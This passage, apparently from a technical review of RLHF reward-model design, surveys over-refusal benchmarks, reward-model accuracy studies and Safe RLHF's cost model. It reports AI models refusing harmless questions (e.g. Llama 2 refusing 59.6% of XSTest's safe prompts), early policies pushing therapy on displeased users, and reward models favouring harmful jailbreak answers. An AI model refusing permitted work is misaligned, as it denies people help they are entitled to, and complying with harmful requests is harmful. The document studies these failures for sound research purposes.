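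People also need to know enough to judge the request. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of sorting prompts into safe and toxic. Experts who knew the guidelines well were right 94% of the time, and a majority vote of three language models was right 93% of the time. Ordinary workers did worse, which Cui and colleagues attributed to the specialised knowledge that many prompts required. Although the experts and models were similarly accurate overall, the models passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe, compared with 8% for the experts.

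Human evaluations are small because they are expensive. Röttger and colleagues had two people classify 450 answers from each of five model configurations, which took 4,500 labels. Liang and colleagues' raters saw at most 50 questions for helpfulness and at most 50 for harmlessness. The top three methods had harmlessness win rates of 59%, 55% and 52%, but their order is uncertain because the standard error could be around five points with so few questions. On helpfulness, Liang and colleagues' own method had a win rate of 78% and the runner-up had 52%, a gap much too large to be sampling noise.

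### Win rates, Elo and sampling error

Pairwise choices give a win rate, usually with a tie counted as half a win. With several policies, researchers often convert win rates into Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. If policy A's rating is $\Delta$ points higher than B's, its expected win rate is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

Dai and colleagues report their results on the Elo scale, where a gap of 245 points gives an expected win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-245/400})$, or about 80%. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, and a gap of 400 gives 91%. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with one point on a reward model's scale equal to about 174 Elo points.

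Elo ratings are relative, so a policy can beat another 80% of the time on harmlessness even if both answer many dangerous requests. A win rate also ignores how much better the winning response was. And a single scale assumes that rating gaps add up. If A leads B by 245 points and B leads C by 245, A should beat C 94% of the time, but judges' actual choices may not match that prediction.

Each win rate is also an estimate from a limited number of prompts. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent prompts, its standard error is

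$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate near 85%, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points with 100 prompts and 1.6 with 500. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 78% to 92% with 100 prompts and from 82% to 88% with 500. On the Elo scale, a 245-point gap measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 44 points.

Chen and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which ties count as half a win. The standard error near 50% would then be about 5.5 points, so their results of 46% and 48% would not be significantly different from 50%.

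Using the same prompts for both policies can make a comparison much more precise. Suppose policy A answers 425 of 500 prompts safely and policy B answers 440, a difference of three percentage points. If each policy had a separate set of 500 prompts, the standard error of that difference would be 2.2 points. If both answered the same 500, with only B safe on 20 prompts and only A safe on 5, the standard error would be 1.0 point, and the difference would be fairly strong evidence that B is safer.

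More prompts can't reduce the variation between training runs. Liang and colleagues trained their models with three random seeds and measured how similar the resulting parameter changes were. For the helpfulness change, the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) was 0.999 with DPO but 0.257 with PPO. This is a reason to distrust comparisons of designs based on one PPO run per policy, although it doesn't show how much the scores varied.

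### XSTest and how it classes refusals

A policy that refuses every request would be completely harmless but useless. Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to detect a milder form of this fault, refusing a harmless question because it resembles a harmful one. The test has 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. The refusal rates here include partial refusals and are for Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and the 2023 version of GPT-4.

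| Type of safe prompt | Example | Llama 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with two meanings | buying a can of coke | 52% | 0% |
| Figurative language | making someone explode with laughter | 80% | 0% |
| Safe targets | gutting a fish | 64% | 0% |
| Safe contexts | building a weapon in Minecraft | 100% | 4% |
| Definitions | what LSD is | 56% | 4% |
| Real discrimination, nonsense group | why white grapes should not have children | 76% | 8% |
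| Nonsense discrimination, real group | why a minority cannot travel through time | 40% | 0% |
| Historical events | the Trail of Tears | 36% | 0% |
| Privacy of public figures | the birth date of Queen Elizabeth II | 12% | 12% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | James Bond's social security number | 80% | 56% |
| All 250 | | 59.6% | 8.4% |

Röttger and colleagues made another 200 questions, the unsafe contrasts, by changing safe questions as little as possible. For example, killing a Python process becomes killing a person. Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Llama 2 fully complied with none of the 200 and GPT-4 with one. The original Mistral 7B instruction model, which refused almost no safe questions, complied with 64% of the unsafe ones.

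Any direct attempt to answer a question counts as full compliance, even if the answer is wrong. A response that declines the question or only suggests a different activity counts as a full refusal. A partial refusal combines refusal and compliance, for instance by objecting to "killing time" and then suggesting ways to pass the time. Pointing out that a question has a false or nonsensical premise counts as compliance.

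Partial refusals are difficult to detect automatically. Human reviewers found that Llama 2 at least partly refused 59.6% of the safe questions. A search for standard refusal phrases put the figure at 48.4%, and GPT-4 as a judge put it at 36.0%, mostly because it recognised few partial refusals. Both methods still ranked Llama 2 highest for over-refusal and the original Mistral model lowest. Phrase matching also wrongly flagged some answers as refusals, such as one that began by expressing sympathy for the death of a hamster. GPT-4 refused to classify 11 of Mistral's most harmful answers.

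Refusal rates also depend on the system prompt. Removing Llama 2's system prompt, without changing the model, lowered its refusals of safe questions from 59.6% to 29.6%. A comparison of reward-model designs therefore has to use the same system prompt for every policy, or none.

Röttger and colleagues warn that XSTest is better for finding a weakness than for showing that a model has none. All its prompts are short English questions, and some are unlikely to occur in practice. The researchers interpret the failures as oversensitivity to particular words, so a model could learn to handle those words and still refuse more complicated harmless requests.

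### OR-Bench and later over-refusal sets

OR-Bench tests such requests on a much larger scale. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, including violence, privacy and self-harm. After removing duplicates, they had Mixtral rewrite each prompt into five that should be harmless but look suspicious. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they voted that a prompt was unsafe, a model without safety training answered it, and the prompt could still qualify if they judged the answer safe.

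From the resulting 80,000 supposedly safe prompts, Cui and colleagues selected a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. They added 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing hard safe ones was 0.89, so most models were safer largely because they refused more prompts of both kinds.

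Prompts enter the hard subset by drawing enough refusals, so the models used to select them have high refusal rates on it, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge for the Claude family. This selection may also concentrate labelling mistakes. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass moderation are toxic. If 90% of these toxic prompts but only 10% of the safe ones drew enough refusals to enter the hard subset, about 14% of the subset would be toxic. The 90% and 10% rates are invented, but they show why some refusals in a hard set may be correct.

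Later sets are meant to find other failures. *FalseReject* (2025) compares eight models on five over-refusal sets. On average, the models refused 12% of XSTest's prompts and 41% of FalseReject's own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 13% and 58%, respectively. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces XSB, a set with 340 safe prompts, and again finds that models with few mistaken refusals refuse fewer unsafe requests. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the safe prompts and 81.3% of the unsafe ones.

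*RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on 141 biology prompts at several levels of risk. It subtracts the refusal rate on benign prompts from the rate on dual-use prompts, which could serve harmful as well as legitimate ends. A model scores zero if it refuses 90% of each kind, or none of either. The score therefore reflects how well a model distinguishes between levels of risk, but it assumes that a model should refuse dual-use requests.

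### Whether XSTest still separates models

Leading models have little room left to improve on XSTest. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) includes XSTest among its five safety tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives the October 2025 results for six models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | XSTest | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
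| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Grok-4 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

Five of the six XSTest scores are within two points of one another, and the standard error for a score of 0.97 on 450 questions is about 0.8 points. The same models' scores still differ widely on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers HELM results for 81 models, lists the test as saturated.

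Deniz and colleagues found a wider range when they tested mostly smaller models. Among their 20 highest-ranked models, XSTest scores ran from 80.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 93.5 for GPT-5 mini, where a higher score means better behaviour. OR-Bench scores ran from 14.8 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B to 98.0 for Grok 3 mini. The five models with the best OR-Bench scores were among the six with the worst XSTest scores. This is probably because the XSTest scores include unsafe prompts, since Deniz and colleagues list 450 items, which is the total with the unsafe contrasts. A permissive model would gain points on OR-Bench's safe prompts and lose some on XSTest's unsafe ones. A model that refused all 450 XSTest prompts would score 44%, and one that answered them all would score 56%. The safe and unsafe results should therefore appear separately.

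OR-Bench results also depend on the subset. *FalseReject* randomly samples any set with more than 1,000 prompts and reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 23% of OR-Bench prompts. Deniz and colleagues' score for the same model implies a refusal rate of about 80% on 1,319 prompts, which are probably the hard subset.

XSTest remains useful for the small, fine-tuned policies that reward-model studies usually train. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, a model fine-tuned to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and only 76.0% of its unsafe ones, so both rates could still improve. *PsychoSafe* (2026) uses the test to check whether a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B had become safer by refusing indiscriminately. It had not, since it refused between 3.6% and 9.2% of the safe prompts, depending on the system prompt.

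### How the choice of prompts changes the axis

The helpfulness score on a plot can measure three different things, depending on the prompts. On harmful prompts, a high score often means that the policy complied, unless the guidelines also reward a well-explained refusal. On ordinary prompts, the score reflects the quality of the answers. On borderline prompts, it mainly shows whether the policy recognises that a request is harmless.

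Here are invented helpfulness scores for two policies, K and L. On harmful requests, their harmlessness scores are 92 and 65.

| Prompts used to measure helpfulness | K | L |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 35 | 70 |
| Ordinary | 78 | 72 |
| Borderline but harmless | 60 | 85 |

How policies K and L compare depends on which prompts researchers use to measure helpfulness. On ordinary prompts, K dominates L. On harmful prompts, L is more helpful, so neither dominates. L is also more helpful on borderline prompts, but for a better reason, since K refuses requests that aren't dangerous.

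A mixed set of prompts can hide this. If the set contains only harmful and ordinary prompts, K and L tie when about 15% are harmful, and L leads when the share is higher. Liang and colleagues drew a third of their 900 helpfulness prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the rest from sets of factual questions and general instructions. If a third of the prompts were harmful, L would lead K by 71 to 64. Kashyap and colleagues instead measured helpfulness on 805 general instructions and harmlessness on 3,021 unsafe examples, so complying with harmful requests could not raise a model's helpfulness score.

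Harmlessness scores also depend on the prompts. Grok-4 and GPT-5 were 8 points apart on the plainly dangerous requests of SimpleSafetyTests, but 58 points apart on HarmBench. A study that used only the easier set could conclude that two designs were equally harmless without testing either on difficult prompts.

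## Experiments on the reward models themselves

Researchers can test a reward model without training a policy. They use it to score new pairs of responses and measure its accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the response that annotators preferred gets the higher score. Random guessing would give 50%. The test takes little enough compute to repeat with many data mixes, model sizes and random seeds.

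Three studies trained separate reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, as well as a pooled model on both. In each study, the pooled model did worse on each type of comparison than the model trained only on that type. However, none of the studies combined the scores from the two separate models, which a design with separate reward models has to do.

### Mixing the data in different proportions

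Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The mixtures ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, and each contained 42,000 comparisons.

Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons scored far below 50% on the other kind. Random guessing would score about 50%, so these models had learned rules that were systematically wrong for the other objective. The helpfulness model presumably favored detailed, compliant answers, which annotators often marked as more harmful when the request was dangerous. The harmlessness model probably favored refusals, which are rarely the better answer to an ordinary question.

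In the separated design, both models score every response. The helpfulness model will often give the worse response a higher score when the request is dangerous, and the harmlessness model will often do so when the request is ordinary, so the combination rule has to rely on the right score for each request. A pooled model is trained on both kinds of prompt and can learn which standard applies. Bai and colleagues suggest that their pooled models may in effect classify the request first and then score the response accordingly.

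Their work on detecting harmful prompts suggests that this classification isn't very hard. They measured how far a model's internal activations on a prompt were from its usual activations on helpfulness prompts. Given ten harmful examples, a detector based on the 52-billion-parameter model rated a random harmful prompt as more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt about 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the 13-million-parameter model.

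Larger reward models were also less sensitive to the mixture. Small models' average accuracy on the two objectives had a distinct peak near the middle of the range. Large models' average accuracy was nearly flat across the middle and fell steeply only near the ends, so they needed only a modest share of each kind of comparison to learn both objectives.

Bai and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed the weight $w$ on harmlessness in the training loss:

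$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}.$$

Raising the weight $w$ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. Average accuracy was higher with a weight of 2 or 3 than with 1. This is about what one would expect, since the main dataset at that stage had roughly 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so a weight of 2.2 would give the two kinds equal influence.

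The small effect at 52 billion parameters helps a developer who wants one reward model to score both helpfulness and harmlessness. But changing $w$ may be a poor way to draw a trade-off curve for a large pooled design, because the reward model hardly changes. The weight might still matter on borderline requests, but these test sets weren't built to measure that.

When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of text summaries to the helpfulness and harmlessness data, large reward models were as accurate on the summaries and on the original data as models trained on each alone. The loss of accuracy when helpfulness and harmlessness are pooled therefore seems to come from the conflict between them rather than from pooling itself.

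### Hiding the objective from the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed that a pooled model can infer from the prompt which objective applies. When they trained one on the original HH-RLHF labels, it scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to ordinary prompts by helpfulness. To stop the prompt from revealing the objective, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite objective, so that an ordinary question could have a harmlessness label and a dangerous one a helpfulness label. When GPT-3.5 labeled comparisons by the same objective as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

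They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each kind of label and on both together, then measured each model's accuracy on HH-RLHF's helpfulness test set. They also had each model score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, with one safe and one harmful response in each pair. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful response got the higher score.

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
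|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard pooled model's helpfulness accuracy was 4.4 points lower than the helpfulness specialist's. It scored the harmful response higher in 47 of the 187 pairs, while the harmlessness specialist did so in 7. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count, since a harmful answer that often wins on helpfulness can rank high overall.

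The harmlessness specialist's 49.5% on helpfulness is close to chance, whereas Bai and colleagues' harmlessness models scored far below chance. The relabelling probably explains the difference. Once harmlessness labels also cover ordinary questions, a reward model no longer learns that refusing is nearly always better. So Bai and colleagues' below-chance results may be due as much to which prompts got which labels as to the two objectives.

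In these figures, the pooled design has a disadvantage that it doesn't normally have with HH-RLHF. The figures are more relevant to datasets such as BeaverTails, in which annotators judge the same responses by both criteria.

### A pooled model that predicts disagreement

The last four rows of the table come from distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose as a remedy. It keeps a single reward model but has it predict a range of scores for each response, to reflect the different judgements the response might get under different objectives. In the mean-and-variance version, response $a$ has a normal distribution of scores with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$. If annotators preferred $a$ to $b$, the loss is

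$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a random score for $a$ exceeds a random score for $b$.

A larger standard deviation pulls this probability towards 50%. If $a$ leads by one point on average and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that $a$ wins 92% of the time. If $a$'s standard deviation rises to 1.5, the prediction falls to 74%. Training therefore tends to give a wide distribution to responses whose wins and losses are hard to predict from their average quality. One example is a helpful answer to a dangerous request, which may win or lose depending on whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

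The categorical version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a response whose ratings are split between very high and very low.

The predicted spread can also show that a dataset mixes objectives. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate $r^2$, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. With the mean-and-variance model, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. Such a low figure would give a developer reason to look for a missing variable, even if nobody had recorded which objective each annotator used.

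The risk-averse version of the model ranks responses by the 1st percentile of each score distribution, which is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$ for a normal distribution. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal ranks higher because its 1st percentile is about −1.2, compared with −3.0 for the harmful answer.

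Risk aversion cut the categorical model's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without affecting its helpfulness accuracy. The standard pooled model is the fairer baseline, because it did better than either new version before risk aversion. The risk-averse categorical model made 22 fewer errors than the standard model on the 187 pairs, a larger difference than chance would explain. Its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower.

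A single network with a richer output did better than the standard pooled model, so at least some of the standard model's weakness came from having only one score per response. The richer network still made over three times as many errors on the jailbreak pairs as the harmlessness specialist. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention training two models and combining them, but they didn't test this.

### Fifty-four small reward models

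Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) give the most detailed comparison in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They used three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. From each of these six models, they trained a helpfulness model, a harmlessness model and a mixed model on HH-RLHF, each with three random seeds, for 54 reward models in all. They tested them on 25 tasks from three public reward model benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

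They conclude that mixed models often underperform the specialists because the two objectives interfere with each other. The table gives average accuracy over the six base models. Its last two columns cover XSTest, where a reward model should score an answer above a refusal if the prompt is safe and below it if the prompt is unsafe.

| Reward model | 17 helpfulness tasks | 8 harmlessness tasks | XSTest, should respond | XSTest, should refuse |
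|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 51.3% | 30.5% | 91.4% | 11.5% |
| Harmlessness | 43.9% | 70.8% | 5.8% | 98.7% |
| Mixed | 50.3% | 60.6% | 63.9% | 86.1% |

The mixed model is worse than each specialist on that specialist's own tasks, by one point for helpfulness and ten for harmlessness. But the XSTest columns show that the specialists get their scores by favoring one kind of response. The helpfulness model nearly always scores the answer higher than the refusal, and the harmlessness model does the reverse. Their averages over the two columns are 51.4% and 52.2%, hardly better than guessing, while the mixed model's is 75.0%. The harmlessness model's 70.8% on the harmlessness tasks also overstates how good it is, because only two of those eight tasks are specifically about prompts that deserve an answer.

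So neither specialist is a better reward model than the mixed one. The two together could be better if a good rule chose between them for each prompt. A perfect rule would score 95% on XSTest, the average of 91.4% and 98.7%, and a rule that always chose wrongly would score about 9%. To match the mixed model, a rule whose mistakes are unrelated to the specialists' mistakes would have to choose correctly for about 77% of prompts, or 84% with the largest SmolLM2 model. That might be difficult on XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately resemble unsafe ones.

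A weighted sum doesn't need to classify prompts, but it has a similar problem. Suppose the helpfulness model always scores the answer two points above the refusal, and the harmlessness model always scores the refusal 1.5 points above the answer. Their sum then favors the answer for every prompt, safe or not. It can favor the answer for safe requests and the refusal for dangerous ones only if at least one of those gaps varies with the danger. Tanwar and Atanasova tested neither kind of rule.

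They also introduce a measure called behavioral retention. Of the items that at least one specialist gets right, it is the share that the mixed model also gets right:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{mixed}} \cap (C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}})|}{|C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}}|},$$

where each $C$ is the set of items that a model gets right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It ranged from 0.96 on a set of standard instructions to 0.24 on one of the adversarial sets in LLMBar, where the worse response looks better on the surface.

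These averages sound low because the standard is very demanding. If the specialists make opposite choices, one of them will be right on nearly every item, even if neither can tell a safe prompt from an unsafe one. Retention is then almost the same as the mixed model's accuracy. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, for example, retention was 0.86 and accuracy was 86.1%. Three models that guessed independently on pairs would have a retention of 0.5.

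The low retention on LLMBar also doesn't necessarily mean that the mixed model lost a skill. The harmlessness model got 74% on that adversarial set, which Tanwar and Atanasova take as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to misleading answers. But the same model got only 18% on the easy AlpacaEval pairs, meaning it scored the clearly worse answer higher about four times in five. A simpler explanation is that it favors answers that look less helpful, which is the right choice when the worse answer is the one that looks helpful.

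### The shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the interference inside the networks. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own data. About half of the neurons selected for either specialist were selected for both, compared with 30% when the same number of neurons per layer were chosen at random.

Setting the selected neurons' activations to zero lowered the harmlessness model's accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and raised its accuracy on helpfulness tasks slightly. In the helpfulness model, the same change lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. These results suggest that the neurons support one objective and suppress the other.

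Noisier scores could also explain the individual results. Without the neurons, the harmlessness model's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on XSTest's unsafe prompts and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on the safe ones. Both figures moved about 27 points towards 50%. Any damage that made the scores noisier would move accuracy towards 50%, raising it wherever it had been below chance. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the scores shrank towards zero.

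In the mixed model, zeroing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while zeroing those on only one specialist's list lowered them by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is clearly important, but it is also about twice the size of either of the others. Since all three reward models start from the same base model, some shared neurons may have already been very active there. Comparing the lists with the base model's most active neurons would test this.

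The best evidence of conflict comes from patching, which copies activations from a specialist into the mixed model. The score was +1 if patching from the two specialists changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if it changed accuracy in opposite directions. The shared neurons averaged −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.04, so the two specialists did not consistently push accuracy in opposite directions there.

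On safety questions, the same neurons seem to carry opposite signals in the two specialists. This is not very surprising, since one specialist nearly always scores the answer higher and the other nearly always scores the refusal higher. It doesn't rule out a single network learning when each is right.

### Model size

Tanwar and Atanasova's own results suggest that larger networks can learn this better. Each model's HH-RLHF accuracy here is on validation data of the kind it was trained on, so the mixed model's figure covers both kinds.

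| SmolLM2 parameters | HH-RLHF, mixed | HH-RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness specialists | Harmlessness tasks, mixed | Harmlessness tasks, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 64.4% | 70.3% and 70.6% | 50.7% | 69.3% |
| 360 million | 68.5% | 72.8% and 72.3% | 62.8% | 71.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 73.2% | 74.5% and 73.8% | 72.1% | 72.5% |

At 135 million parameters, the mixed model is about 6 points behind the specialists on HH-RLHF and almost 19 behind on the harmlessness tasks. At 1.7 billion, the gaps shrink to about one point and less than half a point. On helpfulness tasks, the largest mixed model gets 57.8% and the specialist 58.3%. This agrees with what Bai and colleagues found four years earlier with other models. GPT-2 doesn't improve as steadily with size, since its largest mixed model did worse than the medium one and varied a lot between seeds.

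The largest model in the three studies, from Bai and colleagues in 2022, had 52 billion parameters. Siththaranjan and colleagues used 7 billion, and Tanwar and Atanasova used at most 1.7 billion because they fine-tuned every parameter and had limited compute. Applying any of these results to a current frontier model means extrapolating. The trend suggests that a large pooled model would lose little accuracy, at least when the prompt shows which objective applies. It doesn't explain why Meta still chose two large reward models for Llama 2.

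### What the comparisons held equal

One can judge how fairly each study compares the two designs by adding up the resources its two separate reward models used and comparing the total with what its pooled model used.

| Study | Comparisons used by the pair | Training steps | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, mixtures | twice as many | twice as many | twice as many |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | the same | about twice as many | twice as many |
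| Tanwar and Atanasova | the same | about the same | twice as many |

In Bai and colleagues' experiment, each specialist trained on 42,000 comparisons of one kind, either helpfulness or harmlessness, while an evenly mixed model trained on 21,000 of each. Two specialists with 21,000 comparisons each would match the mixed model's total data, but the experiment didn't include them. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each specialist two passes through its data and the pooled model one pass through everything, so that all three took about the same number of steps. That makes the individual models comparable, but the two specialists together get twice as much training as the pooled model.

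Tanwar and Atanasova come closest to a matched comparison, since their specialist and mixed setups differ only in total parameters. They tested models of different sizes, which allows a rough check on whether that difference explains the results. Two 135-million-parameter specialists, with 270 million parameters between them, reach 70% to 71% on HH-RLHF, while a single 360-million-parameter mixed model reaches only 68.5%. At this size, then, extra capacity doesn't fully account for the specialists' lead, although their scores assume that the right specialist judges every pair.

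Their mixed model was also trained on unbalanced data, since HH-RLHF has well over twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones. This may be why it lost ten points on harmlessness tasks and only one on helpfulness tasks. Giving harmlessness more weight, as Bai and colleagues did, might have narrowed the harmlessness gap without a second model.

### Rankings of existing reward models

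If one model could not judge both qualities well, reward models that judge helpfulness well should judge harmlessness badly. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 reward models, including general-purpose language models used as judges, on 49 kinds of request. Among the top ten, they found a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings, and they conclude that it is hard for a reward model to be competitive at both.

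However, the scores listed for all 19 models have a rank correlation of about +0.67, so models that are better at one quality tend to be better at the other. Looking only at the top ten can by itself produce a negative correlation, because a model that is weak on one quality makes the top ten only if it is strong on the other.

GPT-4o is a counterexample to the trade-off. It ranked first on harmlessness and still picked the more helpful response in 81.5% of pairs, compared with 83.8% for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the weaker harmlessness scores may reflect safety rules rather than poor judgement, since Zhou and colleagues note that these rules sometimes led language models to give neutral verdicts on harmful material. The models also differ in size and training data, so the rankings can't show how much pooling worsens performance.

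### What accuracy predicts about a policy

Accuracy is useful for detecting severe failures. For example, a reward model that scores the harmful response higher in half of the jailbreak pairs is unlikely to teach a policy to refuse such requests. Smaller differences in accuracy are harder to interpret, partly because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while policy training also depends on the size of the gap between the scores.

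Tanwar and Atanasova found that the mixed models' scores were closer to zero even when the models ranked the responses correctly. Bai and colleagues also found that their pooled models were slightly underconfident. For the ideal policy, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty, so a policy trained on the mixed model could move less from its starting point at the same settings. If all the scores shrink by the same factor, a developer can correct this by rescaling them.

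With two reward models, the relative scale of their scores matters too. Suppose a harmful answer leads by 2 points on helpfulness and a refusal leads by 3 on harmlessness. The sum favors the refusal. If the harmlessness model's scores were half as large, the sum would favor the harmful answer, but each model would still rank every pair the same way and so have the same accuracy. Measuring each model's accuracy separately therefore can't establish how well their summed scores rank answers.

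Zhou and colleagues tested whether reward models that rank higher on benchmarks also select better responses. They had reward models choose the best of five responses and measured the quality of the chosen responses on other benchmarks. Rankings on RMB correlated positively with the results, especially when the RMB test also required finding the best of several responses. Rankings on RewardBench, which supplies most of Tanwar and Atanasova's tasks, correlated poorly. Zhou and colleagues did not train policies by reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable for this purpose.

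Scoring responses during training is harder for a reward model than choosing among five responses, because the policy gradually moves towards responses unlike those in the test set. In Bai and colleagues' work, one reward model's accuracy was 74% on comparisons of responses from the earliest language models, 70% on those from a better system and 67% on those from trained policies. As the responses improved, the differences between them became harder to judge. When crowdworkers compared policies from different stages of training, their ratings did not match the gains that the reward model's scores predicted.

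Some early policies also recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, because refusals are easy to learn and score well on dangerous prompts. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in policy training. The same reward model can therefore produce policies that balance helpfulness and harmlessness differently, depending on the training prompts.

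## Policies trained on one overall preference or on two

A reward model's accuracy gives only a rough idea of how a policy trained on it will behave. Two Peking University studies, Dai et al. (2023) on Safe RLHF and Ji et al. (2024) on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, trained some policies on one overall preference and others on separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The policies trained on separate judgements were better in both studies, but their training also used extra labels, a second scoring model and an adaptive constraint, any of which could explain the result.

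### How Safe RLHF collects its labels

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They chose it partly because it gives both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, they collected three to six different responses. Annotators checked every response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses in pairs, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

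Annotators need some training to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers wrote guides with examples after learning, in early discussions with the annotation firm, that workers might find the separation artificial and hard to follow. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers.

In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues show the labels for the serial-killer request described earlier. The labels include two opposing rankings, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They also mark Response A, the refusal, as safe and Response B, the detailed answer, as unsafe. An annotator asked for one overall preference would give only a single ranking, in this case favoring A.

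### What the safety labels add to the cost model

The reward model for helpfulness uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model $C$ has two more terms. For a pair in which $y_w$ is more harmful than $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a response with an unsafe label and $-1$ for one with a safe label. The last two terms treat each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary of safety and has a cost of zero.

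Suppose the model gives Response B a cost of 2 and Response A a cost of −1. The comparison term is 0.05 and the label terms are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total loss of 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged, but A now has a cost of 2 despite its safe label, so the total rises to 2.18. The label terms therefore keep the zero point from shifting.

Dai and colleagues also trained a cost model on the first round's harmlessness comparisons without the safety labels. It ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly but classified only 55.4% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. With the labels, these figures were 74.5% and 95.6%, so the labels seem to have improved both ranking and classification. The reward model trained on overall preferences had no such labels.

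### The constraint and its multiplier

The limit on the average cost is

$$J_C = \mathbb{E}[C] + d \leq 0,$$

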